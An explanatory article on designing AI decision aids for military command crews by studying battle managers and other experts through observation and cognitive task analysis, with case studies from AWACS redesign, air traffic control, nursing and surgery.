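# Building AI decision tools by observing military command crews

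## What command crews do and why developers watch them

Command and control (C2) is the work of deciding what military forces should do, directing them, and following what happens. A commander holds the authority, but a crew at radar screens and radios does much of the minute-by-minute work, whether in an aircraft, on a ship or in a room on the ground. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) tools for these crews start by watching one at work, then build software around what they saw and test it with crews of the same kind. The US Air Force followed this pattern in a series of short trials, which it calls sprints, in 2025 and 2026. The approach predates these tools. In the early 1990s researchers redesigned the controller's station on a radar aircraft after studying how its users thought, and the US Navy began a research programme along similar lines after one of its cruisers shot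 down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

This work rests on the assumption that skilled operators know things about their job that no manual contains, and that software will work badly for them if its developers don't know those things too. This is plausible, and parts of it have decent evidence. But it would not show that the resulting tools make fast, dangerous decisions safer, which is harder to test.

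### A battle manager at work

*Command and Control* (2025), the U.S. Air Force's official doctrine, splits C2 into planning, preparing, executing and assessing. Battle management is the executing part, which involves directing weapons, sensors and support, often in real time, within the level of risk the commander has accepted. Battle managers track aircraft and other objects and assign friendly forces to tasks. On radar aircraft, the older title for this role is weapons director.

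*Designing for Performance* (Klinger, Andriole and colleagues, 1993) describes the work of weapons directors aboard the Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS), an aircraft that carries a long-range radar and a crew to act on what the radar detects. Three weapons directors typically divide the airspace into lanes, and a more experienced senior director coordinates them. Each weapons director is responsible for every aircraft in their lane, friendly or hostile.

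When an unidentified aircraft enters one of these lanes, the director has to watch it long enough to judge what its pilot intends, and must have a fighter within reach in case the pilot is hostile. Keeping a fighter within reach takes constant work because fighters run out of fuel. At any moment some are on patrol, some are refuelling in the air, some are heading home and others are taking off to replace them. Directors call this pattern "fighter flow". If a director lets it lapse, there may be no fighter in position when a hostile aircraft attacks.

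Meanwhile the director listens to four outside radio channels for pilots and two inside channels for the rest of the crew. Two pilots may call the same director at once on different channels. To send a fighter towards the intruder, the director also has to enter a "commit" command that links the two aircraft on the system. In 1993 the system had nearly a hundred such commands, and directors regularly used about twenty. The director must also check that each label on the screen stays on the right radar dot, because a data link sends the picture to a command centre on the ground and to other AWACS aircraft, and a misplaced label misleads all of them.

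The equipment has changed since then, but the job is recognisably the same. Brown's Air Force article, *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo*, quotes an officer who thinks the most important skill is setting the right priorities. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Managing the CENTCOM Air Battle*, an AWACS officer says his refuelling plan changes constantly because tankers break down and aircraft suddenly need extra fuel. His missions regularly last more than twelve hours, and his aircraft has twenty mission radios. The war with Iran has added to the crews' work. *Iran Shows the Emerging Crisis of the U.S. Airborne Battle Management Fleet* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, singles out the tasks of coordinating aircraft in crowded airspace and organising the response to low-flying drones and cruise missiles in that war.

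### What makes the tempo high

Command and control (C2) work is hard for reasons beyond its speed. Many fast jobs become easy with practice. Ockerman, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring Cognitive Aspects of Command and Control*, list eight features that psychologists associate with difficult real-world decisions, including time stress, high stakes, changing conditions and competing goals. They argue that C2 has all eight.

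The features make one another worse. A battle manager with ambiguous data would like to wait for better data, but a jet covers several miles in the time it takes to ask a question. Sending a fighter for a closer look may provoke the other pilot, which changes the situation the battle manager was trying to read. Time spent on one aircraft also takes attention away from the rest of the lane. Ockerman and colleagues also report a preliminary experiment in which a team of six planned a long-range strike with data of varying quality. When the data were inconsistent, the team made less accurate decisions, and its members felt more mental strain and time pressure.

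Mistakes can kill people on the crew's own side within a minute or two. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) recounts how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American jet over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed another. By the time commanders saw the error coming, they could no longer stop it. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American F-16 crashed on 4 December 2026 after another American aircraft fired on it; the pilot ejected and survived. In March, Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es.

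### How experts decide under these conditions

Experienced people under time pressure mostly don't make decisions the way textbooks describe, by listing the options, weighing each one and picking the best. Klinger and colleagues describe earlier research by one of them, the psychologist Gary Klein, on commanders at difficult urban fires. Quite often the commanders carried out the first action that came to mind, and it worked. They insisted that they never tried to work out whether one option was better than another.

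Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision, in which an expert recognises the type of situation and takes the first action that seems workable. Once a fire commander recognises the kind of fire, the response is usually obvious.

Klinger and colleagues retell an example from the Persian Gulf. An American cruiser was escorting an unarmed ship when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began to circle, coming closer with each orbit. Both pilots turned on their search radars. Then the lead pilot locked his fire-control radar, which guides weapons, onto the ships. Under the rules in force, this was a hostile act, and the captain could lawfully have fired.

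He tried to imagine that the pilots meant to attack, but their behavior didn't fit. Pilots preparing an attack would hardly circle in plain view and keep their radars on even when the circle took them away from the ships. Everything they did was consistent with harassment. He prepared his ship to defend itself but held fire, and no attack came.

The captain did compare two explanations of what he was seeing, but he did not compare courses of action. Klinger and colleagues think the same is true of weapons directors. Standard procedures and rules of engagement settle most responses in advance, so the hard part is working out what is happening.

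This is good evidence of how experts decide, but much weaker evidence that they decide well. Klinger and colleagues accept that nobody can say whether the captain was right, even with hindsight. The same reasoning might have failed against a pilot who behaved oddly and really meant to attack. They also accept that comparing options suits people who lack the experience to recognise the situation.

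*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) distinguishes designers who start from how people ought to decide, and tend to build for optimisation, from those who start from how people actually decide, and usually try to support human judgement without replacing it. Many AI tools for C2 propose courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what, where and when. A ranked list of such plans would have done little for the captain, whose problem was working out what the F-4s were up to. It might greatly help a battle manager with twenty known targets and a limited stock of weapons, because there are far more possible pairings than anyone can hold in mind. A developer can find out which of these problems a crew has by watching it work.

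### Studying the work before building

User-centred design is the general name for design that starts from study of the users and their work and tests each version with them. The usual reference is ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), from the International Organization for Standardization, which prefers the term "human-centred" but notes that people often use the two interchangeably. The cycle goes like this:

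- Study the users, their tasks and the surroundings they work in.
- Specify what the users need from the system.
- Build a design, which at first may be no more than a sketch.
- Test it with users, then return to whichever step the test has put in doubt.

The repetition is needed because nobody can write a complete specification at the start. Many needs become clear only when people have a design to react to. ISO also lists a wrong or incomplete understanding of users' needs as a major source of system failure.

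Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, argues for the first step with examples of systems that contained the right data but still failed their users. In one, his team watched three airline crews handle a fuel leak in a simulator. The flight engineers all found the leak by comparing the gauges for different tanks. None of them could accurately estimate how fast the fuel was leaking, and none noticed when the leak stopped, so the pilots continued emergency measures they no longer needed. The gauges showed fuel levels, but nobody had told the designers that crews needed the rate of change.

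In another example, the watchstander in an emergency team had to find a substitute when someone failed to answer the call-out. The designers provided one screen of team categories, one of names and one of people who had called back. To work out who had *not* called back, the watchstander had to remember names from one screen to the next and rule out those who had, amid noise and interruptions. In a third case, a radar aircraft flew slowly and close to enemy lines, but the initial design for its self-defence controls included a menu that was nineteen levels deep in one place.

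Klein's company sold this kind of analysis and he chose the examples, so they don't show how often designers go wrong. Only the fuel leak example involved watching skilled people at work. The watchstander and the self-defence operator were new jobs with no experienced operators to watch, so Klein's team had to reason out what decisions the jobs would involve. The lesson common to all three is that developers should understand the decision before they build. Observation is one way to do that, and an obvious one when a working crew exists.

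### Knowledge that people do not put into words

Developers need to visit operators because much of what operators know is tacit knowledge, which skilled people use in their work but do not, or cannot, put into words. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and in everyday use it covers several things that pose quite different problems for a developer.

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may even have the wrong theory of it. People recognise a familiar face at once, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. Polanyi argues that a skilled person relies on the details in order to attend to the whole, and can't do that while attending to the details. A batsman who looks at his bat, for example, misses the ball. Polanyi allows that study can recover some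 of the details, but never all of them, and a learner still has to find the knack of combining them. A battle manager who senses that a radar track "looks wrong" may be in this position, in which case her explanation of why may be sincere but mistaken.

Other knowledge stays hidden only because no one asks about it. Klein describes a supervisor at a petrochemical plant who was showing off a new computer system that had replaced unreliable pen-and-ink recorders. As they talked, he reluctantly admitted that the old recorders had let operators see many readings at once, and that they could no longer do some things, such as a rapid restart. Polanyi would not have called this knowledge tacit in his strict sense, because the supervisor could put it into words, but a developer who never has that conversation still misses it.

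Crews also have *distributed* knowledge, which is spread among the members so that no one has all of it. On an AWACS, according to AFCENT, the US air command for the Middle East, surveillance technicians work out the status of unknown aircraft and pass it to the weapons team, whose members talk to the pilots. *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System*, by Stewart, Stanton and colleagues, reports a study of such a crew in simulated air battles. They argue that each person or device holds its own part of the picture, and that these parts may differ a good deal and still fit together. They also found that who or what held the knowledge changed between phases of a battle. Interviewing even the best operator on board would therefore produce only that operator's share.

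### What "safer" means

For a command crew, safety means fewer wrongful attacks on friendly forces and civilians, and fewer losses and accidents on the crew's own side. These goals can conflict. The captain who held fire against the F-4s lowered the risk of a wrongful attack by accepting more risk to his own ship. A trial that measures only one kind of harm could therefore show an improvement while another kind gets worse.

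Better decisions might reduce several harms at once. Klein describes a tool to help planners judge whether a bomb had already destroyed its target. The tool was meant to prevent needless repeat attacks and so put fewer pilots, and potentially fewer civilians, at risk. Klein offers no measurement of this effect.

Developers more often measure what is easier to count. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), on the second Air Force sprint, reports that AI produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated thirty times as many options as unaided crews, with comparable accuracy. It gives no figure for attacks on the wrong target. Speed improves safety if the crew uses the time saved to check the recommendations, but reduces it if the crew fires sooner. If one in ten options is unsound, increasing the number of options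 from ten to three hundred also increases the number of unsound ones the crew must catch from one to thirty.

Users' opinions are a poor substitute too. The weapons directors who tried the redesigned AWACS station in the 1990s felt that their workload had gone up, yet an expert who did not know which display they were using rated their performance more than 25% higher. It seems at least as likely that a crew will like a tool and trust it too much. ISO defines satisfaction separately from effectiveness (how accurately and completely users reach their goals) and efficiency (the resources they use to do so), and its standard does not cover safety in detail. The people most exposed to a battle manager's mistakes, such as a pilot returning to the carrier or the passengers on an airliner, do not use the software, so a user survey would not include them.

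Air Force doctrine makes a similar distinction between measures of performance, which assess whether a force carries out its tasks correctly, and measures of effectiveness, which assess whether those tasks are the right ones. A crew that shoots down a friendly jet quickly and by the correct procedure does well on performance but very badly on effectiveness.

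## How to observe a crew and question its experts

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for learning what experts notice, judge and decide. Most of the methods are interviews, because much of a battle manager's work is invisible to an observer. The sensible order is to learn the domain, choose the crews and situations, watch and record, and then interview people about what they did. Developers often skip a step. The team that redesigned the AWACS station in the early 1990s went straight from manuals to interviews, and Klinger and colleagues mention no observation of a working crew until directors tried the prototype.

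### Preparing for the visit

An interviewer who doesn't know basic terms such as "tanker" wastes the expert's time and won't notice when an answer is odd. The AWACS team began with handbooks, student guides and charts of every step in committing a fighter to an intercept. Militello (2026) says in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that this preparation may take several weeks.

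MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, supported a Pentagon programme to build command software for space operations. Looking back in *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (2020), Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues at MITRE thought the programme should have started with a model of how the operators' work flowed. That would have helped the software companies understand the job and fit their tools together.

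Developers should study the kind of crew that will use the tool, including someone from every role. On the AWACS, senior directors sat at the same console as weapons directors but did rather different work, following the whole battle and talking to pilots less often. A developer who watched only one of these roles would design the tool for that role alone.

Difficult decisions are rare on an ordinary shift, so developers usually need an exercise or a simulator to see any. A medical project that Militello worked on shows how to choose the scenarios. To train doctors to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, the team built six simulated cases from incidents that doctors had described. One case looked like simple fluid loss until later information pointed to sepsis. Another was a heart-rhythm disorder that doctors could easily mistake for sepsis, included so that sepsis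 would not always be the right answer. Similarly, some of the intruders in a battle manager's scenario should turn out to be harmless, so that the observer also learns how a crew decides to hold fire.

### Watching and recording

Plain observation takes as long as the mission and needs permission, some knowledge of the job, and either a seat near the crew or good recordings. It produces a timed record of who spoke to whom, which commands they entered, what was on their screens and, with an eye tracker or a well-placed camera, where they looked. All of this should be timed by the same clock so that analysts can later tell, for example, whether a director went quiet before or after a new radar track appeared. Handwritten notes are still useful, mainly as a list of moments to ask about.

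Some important things are easy to count this way. To enter a command, a weapons director had to look away from the radar display to a panel of about a hundred switches. Klinger and colleagues report that this took an experienced director perhaps three to five seconds, and that in busy periods directors did it up to six times a minute. At that rate, they spent 18 to 30 seconds of every minute looking away from the radar. The team got these estimates from interviews, and a camera would have given more reliable ones. But a camera would not have shown that looking away made directors lose their sense of how all the aircraft fitted together.

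Other things appear on a recording but mean little without an explanation. In one intercept over Iraq, a director guided fighters towards enemy aircraft and then stopped talking to the pilots. An observer would have logged a silence, but the team learned in the interview that the director had switched from guiding the pilots to listening to them. The team wanted to know when and why directors do this.

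The same director had sent every available fighter against the enemy, leaving none to protect the AWACS. This departed from standard practice, and the director had become too absorbed in the intercept to call for replacements. The intercept succeeded, so it would look like skilled work on a recording, and a tool that copied the director's actions would repeat the omission.

Thinking aloud is an obvious way to fill such gaps. The operator gives a running commentary while working, which adds no time and shows the order of the operator's thoughts. It suits a problem on paper or a simulation that someone can pause, but it is a poor fit for a weapons director, who is already listening to six channels and talking on some of them. If Polanyi was right that skilled people can't attend to the details of a skill while using it, the commentary may also change the performance. Klinger and colleagues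 cite a 1989 study by their colleague Beth Crandall, who compared thinking aloud with interviews about past incidents. They say such interviews yield more information than experts' unstructured reports usually do, and that the information is more varied and specific.

A better option for live work is to record first and ask questions afterwards. In *Incident command in the UK Fire and Rescue Service*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) recorded first-person video of commanders at real incidents. They had the footage coded independently and also used it to guide the commanders' recall. The commanders' decisions departed markedly from the models behind the official guidance, so a developer who relied on that guidance would have designed a tool for a decision process the commanders didn't use.

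For a crew, it also helps to map who talks to whom. One way to do this is an interview that Dominguez and colleagues call the wagon wheel. The interviewer writes one operator's name in the middle of a sheet and draws a spoke to each person the operator communicates with. Together they mark what passes along each spoke, how often, and what gets in the way. The interview takes about half an hour per person. It records what operators believe about their communications, so the developer should compare it with the radio and chat logs.

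### Concept maps and incident interviews

Concept maps suit the first conversations with an expert. The interviewer asks a very broad question and draws the answer as the expert speaks, putting each idea in a circle and linking the circles with labelled arrows. The expert can correct the map on the spot. The AWACS team asked each weapons director (WD), "How do you organize the WD task in your mind?"

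The team held three such sessions. They learned the vocabulary and got questions to ask later from the maps, such as which cues matter most and when. But people who hadn't been in the room found the maps hard to follow, and the team sometimes had to redraw them as flow charts. A map shows how an expert organises a subject but contains little about what the expert does when, for example, two pilots call at once.

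The critical decision method gets closer to that. In this interview, an expert goes through one difficult real incident several times, answering set questions. Klein's company developed it for fire commanders, who relied on subtle cues they found hard to put into words. The idea is that an expert thinking about one particular fire can say things that wouldn't come to mind about fires in general. Dominguez and colleagues allow 90 minutes to more than two hours for the interview and divide it into four passes.

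In the first pass, the interviewer asks for an incident that tested the expert's skill and lets the expert tell it from beginning to end. One weapons director described a flight near Iceland, with orders to intercept two Russian aircraft only if they entered Icelandic airspace. The Russians flew along the boundary, turned in, turned away and turned in again, while two friendly fighters shadowed them on the other side. When the friendly fighters ran short of fuel, two British fighters took over but developed mechanical trouble. A British tanker, making radio calls as if it were a fighter, then escorted the Russians out of the area.

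Next, the interviewer and the expert build a timeline, fill in gaps and mark each point where the expert made a decision or came to understand the situation differently. In the Iceland case, one such point came when the friendly fighters asked for fuel. Militello notes that interviewers often struggle with this step, and that the account can become confused if the timeline isn't settled before the detailed questions begin.

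The third pass is the longest and most valuable. At each point on the timeline, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they took it to mean, what they were trying to achieve and what else they considered doing. The Iceland director mentioned slight lapses in awareness even though only a handful of aircraft were involved. Heavy traffic could not be the cause, so the interviewers looked for another and traced the lapses to the switch panel.

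The interviewer finishes with "what if" questions. Dominguez and colleagues suggest asking what the expert would have done after losing contact with the rest of the team. The answers help find the limits of a rule, but they are guesses, so the interviewer should keep them separate from the record of what happened.

The method favours memorable events. Routine skills rarely come up, and neither do mistakes the expert never noticed. The method also gives only one person's view of an event that involved several people. Klinger and colleagues accept that these memories may not be perfectly reliable.

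### A shorter set of interviews

The critical decision method takes practice, and the US Navy wanted a method its course designers could use without long training. Klein's company responded with applied cognitive task analysis, a set of three simpler interviews. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) describe and test these interviews in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*.

- **The task diagram.** The expert breaks a job into three to six steps and says which of them need judgement or problem-solving. Militello says it generally takes 20 minutes or less, though Dominguez and colleagues allow up to an hour. It shows where to ask further questions and little else.
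- **The knowledge audit.** The interviewer works through a list of ways in which experts differ from novices and asks for a real example of each. One question is about a time when the standard procedure wouldn't have worked, and another about a time when the equipment was misleading. For every example the interviewer also asks which cues the expert used and why a novice would find the situation hard. This takes one to two hours. The examples are short, so they don't show how a situation developed.
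- **The simulation interview.** The expert works through a prepared scenario, which can be a page of text, and lists the main decisions in it. At each one the interviewer asks questions such as "What do you think is going on here?" and what an inexperienced person might get wrong. This also takes one to two hours. Several experts can respond to the same scenario, which makes their differences easy to see, but the interview can't reach anything that the scenario's writer left out.

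Militello and colleagues suspect that such methods lose power as they become simpler, and that their own methods yield more superficial information than the critical decision method. They had no good way to measure the loss.

Dominguez and colleagues describe a longer version of the knowledge audit for tools that include AI. The interviewer describes the planned system, asks where the crew's present automation is unreliable, and then asks questions such as to what extent the operator would need to predict what the new system will do. The answers are partly speculation because the system doesn't exist yet.

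### From thirteen interviews to eleven recommendations

After the concept maps, the AWACS team held critical decision interviews with 13 people. Each interview lasted about two hours, for a total of about 26 hours. According to Dominguez and colleagues, an hour of recording takes four to six hours to transcribe by hand, so transcribing all the interviews would have taken about 104 to 156 hours. Speech-recognition software can now do much of that work, but researchers still have to decide what the answers mean, which is slower.

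The team used the transcripts to divide each incident into snapshots, and noted what the director was attending to, which cues mattered and what information was missing. For each function, such as search and rescue, they also checked whether the display showed what the director needed.

The remaining approach came from a single interview, and the team might never have tried it if they had interviewed someone else. One director had worked on a manual radar, where controllers mark each aircraft with a grease pencil at every sweep. He believed that the marking kept controllers engaged, and that on the AWACS it was too easy to "get lost in your scope". The team then searched the other incidents for signs of this, and for cases where the newer system had the advantage.

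The team grouped the resulting themes under attention, memory, awareness of the situation, workload and decisions. They thought of about fifty changes to the display. They consulted experienced directors as they narrowed the list, and dropped roughly forty changes because the aircraft's technology could not support them or the expected benefit was too small. Eleven were left, and the team had the budget to build four.

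| Recommendation | Problem that directors had described | Built? |
|---|---|---|
| Circles around the most threatening and most valuable aircraft | Important aircraft got lost in a cluttered display | Yes |
| On-screen menu of common commands | Looking away at the switch panel | Yes |
| Blue water on the map | Land and water were hard to tell apart | Yes |
| "Nominate" button that suggests which fighter to send | Slow responses because directors didn't know which fighters were free | Yes |
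| Key commands on the trackball and keyboard | Hands and eyes had to move to the switch panel | No |
| Radar dots in different colours for friend and enemy | Dots were indistinguishable when aircraft converged | No |
| Scorecard of available fighters and tankers | Too much to remember in busy periods | No |
| Filter to show one kind of aircraft at a time | Finding the nearest tanker among many tracks | No |
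| Side view of the airspace | Aircraft at different heights looked like one | No |
| Animation of a planned intercept | Directors had to work out the geometry in their heads | No |
| Automation of parts of the job on request | Overload in busy periods | No |

It took the team three designs to turn what directors told them into a usable on-screen menu. They knew from the Iceland interview and similar ones that directors needed to enter commands without looking away. They first sketched a pull-down menu, but it covered part of the radar picture when open, perhaps the part the director needed. They then moved the menu to the bottom of the screen, over a table of flight data, but each command took two actions there, compared with one on the old panel. So they put 24 buttons down the right-hand side.

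Three directors tried this version in a simulator, and none saw any value in it. Team members who had taken part in the interviews watched them use it and saw what was going wrong. The team cut the buttons to 16 and put them in an order similar to that of the old switches. They also let the director jump to the menu with one press of a trackball button and jump back with another, while a mark on the screen kept the director's place. In a second test, two weeks after the first, directors accepted the display much more readily.

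Klinger and colleagues say they would have dropped the menu if they had gone by users' opinions alone. The interviews had convinced them the need was real, so they looked for faults in the design instead. This seems to have been the right decision, but the same conviction could also lead a team to keep a bad idea. The later trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much the menu contributed.

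The team made less good use of what directors told them about the computer's data. Nobody trusted the intercept geometry it proposed, because it sometimes lacked information about what kind of intercept the director was running, and its data could be wrong or ten seconds old. Directors also distrusted its figures for fuel and weapons. Yet the Nominate button was supposed to suggest fighters based partly on their position, speed, fuel and weapons. Directors could reject a suggestion, but to judge it they would have needed to check the same doubtful data.

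Of the eleven recommendations, Nominate is the closest to a present-day AI tool that proposes courses of action. The team tested it with users less than the others because the software wasn't ready for either pilot test.

### How far to trust the results

Thirteen interviews gave the AWACS team more ideas than it could use. The sepsis project had a similar yield, with 23 incidents from 14 interviews. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* describes an earlier study of 22 experienced neonatal intensive care nurses, who could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests. Some of the cues the researchers identified were not in the nursing literature of the time. This is probably the best argument for the interviews, since reading alone would not have turned up those cues.

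It is less clear whether another interviewer would get the same answers. Robert Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the evidence on the critical decision method in 1998. According to Militello's summary of their review, experts who described an incident again after three and five months gave the same account, and independent nurses judged one study's findings accurate, useful and specific. Militello gives no percentages, and an expert can consistently repeat a mistaken explanation.

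Militello and colleagues ran a more demanding test of the shorter interviews. They recruited 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the jobs they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders, and 11 interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians, who identify radar signals and judge whether each is a threat. All the students attended a two-hour introduction. About half then trained for six hours in the three interviews, while the others planned their own interviews. Each student led one interview, watched another, and wrote up the results as a table of the job's mental demands and a set of training materials.

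Raters classed 93% of the items in the trained students' tables as about thinking and not just procedure. Experts judged that over 90% of the content was knowledge that only experienced people would have. Accuracy, however, depended on the field. A fire instructor rated 92% of the students' learning objectives as accurate, but only 54% of those for electronic warfare were rated accurate. Some of the errors were wrong terminology in a very technical job. This supports the advice to learn the domain first, which the students had little chance to do.

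The trained students felt more confident, but on most measures their work was not clearly better than that of the students who had made up their own questions. The groups were small, and individuals varied a lot. The untrained students had also learned in the introduction what kind of information to look for, which may have been most of what they needed. Militello's summary of the evaluation reports the good results but leaves out the comparison between the groups.

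The students' lists also differed from one another. The researchers gave up trying to measure the overlap because they could not decide whether "look of the smoke" and "color and movement of smoke" were the same item. They then sorted the items into eight broad types of thinking. Trained students consistently covered how experts gather information and assess a situation, but they covered diagnosis, prediction and choice inconsistently. Their assignments did concentrate on assessment, but the developer of a tool that recommends actions would also need to know about those three types.

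Even the sorting involves judgement. Two raters agreed on 74% of the items they both sorted, which sounds high, but some agreement happens by chance. Dominguez and colleagues recommend a statistic called kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa would be about 0.70 if the raters used all eight types equally often, which would give 12.5% agreement by chance, but only 0.48 if nearly everything fell evenly into two types, which would give 50%.

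Much of this evidence comes from people who developed the methods, several of whom worked for the same company. It is enough to show that careful interviews bring out useful knowledge that manuals lack, but not that any one named method works much better than sensible questions from a well-prepared interviewer.

### Whose way of working

Staff at the Shadow Operations Center, an Air Force battle laboratory in Nevada, found that four people may do the same task in four different ways. A developer who watches only one of them will build that person's habits into the software.

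Dominguez and colleagues recommend studying three or four practitioners when people do a task in several ways, and Militello and colleagues generally recommend three to five experts. Neither figure comes from a test, and both seem low. If one operator in four uses a particular method, a random sample of four operators will miss it about 32% of the time. A random sample of 13, the number in the AWACS project, will miss it about 2% of the time. Three to five people may be enough to learn the outline of a job, but not to find out how much operators' methods vary.

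Random selection is rare. Units tend to offer whoever is free, or their star performers, and rank and flying hours are imperfect guides to skill. In the AWACS trial, directors with a middling number of hours did worse than the newest ones, possibly because they had spent less time in the simulator recently. In the sepsis simulations, the odds that an experienced doctor would recognise the condition were 2.6 times those for a novice, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 13.8. The data are therefore also compatible with no difference, though Militello takes them as evidence that the experts were better. It is safer to choose people by their performance on the task itself, where that has been measured, and to include some novices for comparison.

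When experts disagree, the developer should find out why before choosing between them. In the student evaluation, two electronic warfare instructors rated the same training materials and agreed on the importance of only 34% of the proposed changes to the manual. They had served on different types of ship, where the job can be very different, and they taught different courses. Each may have been right about his own ship, so averaging their ratings could have produced a description that fit neither job.

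The record should therefore keep each version separate and note the person's role, equipment and experience, and the conditions in which they work that way. The developer can later ask whether a difference reflects the situation, the equipment, personal habit or a mistake. The sepsis team did something similar for capillary refill, a check of how quickly blood returns to the skin after someone presses on it. Doctors relied on it heavily but judged it in different ways, so the team listed all the cues the doctors described.

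## What observation misses and how the gaps show

In November 1980 Edwin Hutchins stood on the bridge of a US Navy ship as it came in to Seattle and wrote down all 61 commands given to the engines and helm over 75 minutes. Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* that he had gone aboard to study the engine room crew but found the team working out the ship's position more interesting. His list of commands could not show how the team did this. He returned to sea in 1984 to study navigation, and realised only after his first period aboard how much it mattered that the thinking was spread across the whole team.

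A developer watching a command crew can miss just as much, but most of the gaps leave some sign, and one who knows what to look for can go back and ask the crew.

### Judgements that produce no action

When a battle manager decides that an aircraft is not a threat, she usually carries on as before, so a log of her commands looks the same as if she had never noticed it.

Nurses who care for premature babies make many judgements of this kind. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes interviews with 19 of them about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20–40% of the babies who develop it. The early signs, such as a swelling belly, are likely to appear in any baby at some point during its stay. When a nurse sees one or two of them, she begins to suspect the disease, checks the baby's chart for a harmless explanation and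 watches for more signs. She usually calls a doctor only when signs of infection appear as well. The nurses' stories contained 117 changes of assessment, up to 11 in a single incident.

An alarm modelled on what the nurses visibly did would go off at about the time they called the doctor. It would miss the earlier period when they only suspected a problem, which matters most because the baby's survival depends on early detection. The nursing textbooks wouldn't have helped much either, since they often listed early and late signs together.

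A developer can suspect a hidden judgement when an operator looks something up and then does nothing with it, keeps returning to the same track, or responds too quickly to have only just started thinking about the problem. These moments are worth asking about when reviewing a recording, even though nothing seems to happen in them.

Interviewers also have to ask about suspicions that came to nothing, because if they ask only for successes they won't hear about the suspicions that experts drop. Militello asked each nurse first for a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, then for one in which she had suspected it and been wrong, and then for one in which she had missed it. For a battle manager, the second question might be about an aircraft that worried her and turned out to be an airliner.

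### Cues that experts use without noticing

With practice, people stop being aware of some of the cues they respond to. They can't mention these cues in an interview, and an observer may not recognise them as cues.

Air traffic controllers provide some well-documented examples because researchers spent years trying to replace their paper flight strips. Each strip shows one aircraft's planned route, height and times. Controllers keep the strips in a rack beside the radar screen, write changes on them and rearrange them. Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* describes four months she spent with a team of controllers near Paris, including nights and weekends. She took detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work and filmed almost half of it. Sociologists including Harper and Hughes had already argued that nobody could understand the strips apart from the work around them, and her observations support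 this.

The strip printer makes a noise a few minutes before each new aircraft arrives. Mackay found that controllers unconsciously begin to prepare when they hear it. They also run their hands down the rack while looking at the radar, which helps them keep count of the aircraft. She saw students who were staring at the radar try to push a fourteenth strip into a column that holds thirteen, which qualified controllers never did.

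Engineers told Mackay that strips mattered because of the information printed on them, and they designed electronic versions to reproduce that information. A silent list on a screen could include every printed word and still lose the warning and the count.

Developers should look for mistakes like the students'. If novices keep making an error that experts never make, the experts are probably using something the novices haven't learned to use. An expert who reacts before anything changes on the screen may be responding to a sound or a colleague's posture. Developers should also follow up on explanations such as "the look of the baby", which Militello's nurses gave as one of their cues.

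Recordings help here if they include the sound of the room. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, nine specialists described a heart bypass operation with short video clips to prompt them, and the researchers drew out 137 separate items, including 33 decisions and 43 pitfalls. They did not compare this with interviews without video, so it isn't clear how many of the items the clips added. A more direct test of a suspected cue is to remove it in a simulator, for example by silencing the printer, and see whether the operators perform worse.

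### How much experts leave out

Some of the few measurements of what experts leave out come from surgery. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open the airway, and compared what they said with a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the surgeons left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the background knowledge and 73% of the decisions.

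The researchers then interviewed the same surgeons, who described an average of 44% of the procedure's steps without prompting and 66% with prompting.

Three surgeons is a very small group, and the list had only five decisions. But the surgeons could well have omitted more than the study counted, because the researchers drew on interviews with three more surgeons to make the reference list, and a step that every surgeon forgot would not be on it. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* also suggests that surgeons omit steps when they describe a procedure. Its researchers tried three ways of getting surgeons to describe how to insert a temporary tube into the main artery of the thigh, and the descriptions from cognitive task analysis were about 70% more complete.

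Even a good interview may therefore miss a third of what an expert does. Interviewing more experts helps if they leave out different steps. If each of three experts left out a random 34% of the steps, only about 4% would be missing from all three accounts. The real figure is likely to be higher, because steps that have become automatic for one expert have probably become automatic for the others.

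Mackay, by contrast, found her controllers extremely articulate about their work, unlike people in several other professions she had studied, and thought this was because they constantly teach apprentices. The surgeons were also teaching, but still left out about half the actions. Perhaps it matters that controllers quiz and debrief their students after each session, while the surgeons were giving a demonstration. But Mackay had no reference list to check the controllers' accounts against, so she could not measure how much they left out.

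### Coordination by ear, hand and shared objects

People who work side by side pass a lot of information without addressing anyone. In Paris, a planning controller dealt with neighbouring sectors by telephone while a radar controller talked to the pilots. She chose her words for both the person on the telephone and the radar controller beside her. When a new aircraft didn't matter yet, she kept its strip out of his sight. If it would matter soon, she moved the strip to the edge of his view, and if it was urgent, she put it on top of the strips he was working with.

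Controllers who were not assigned to a position sat nearby and chatted, but they were also following the traffic. One would break off mid-sentence, deal with a problem at the next position and return, sometimes half an hour later, to finish the sentence. Controllers rarely had to ask for help because somebody had usually started helping already. A visiting American pilot saw them chatting and commented on how relaxed their life was. A developer who shared the pilot's view might give each controller a headset and a private screen, and the others would no longer know when to step in.

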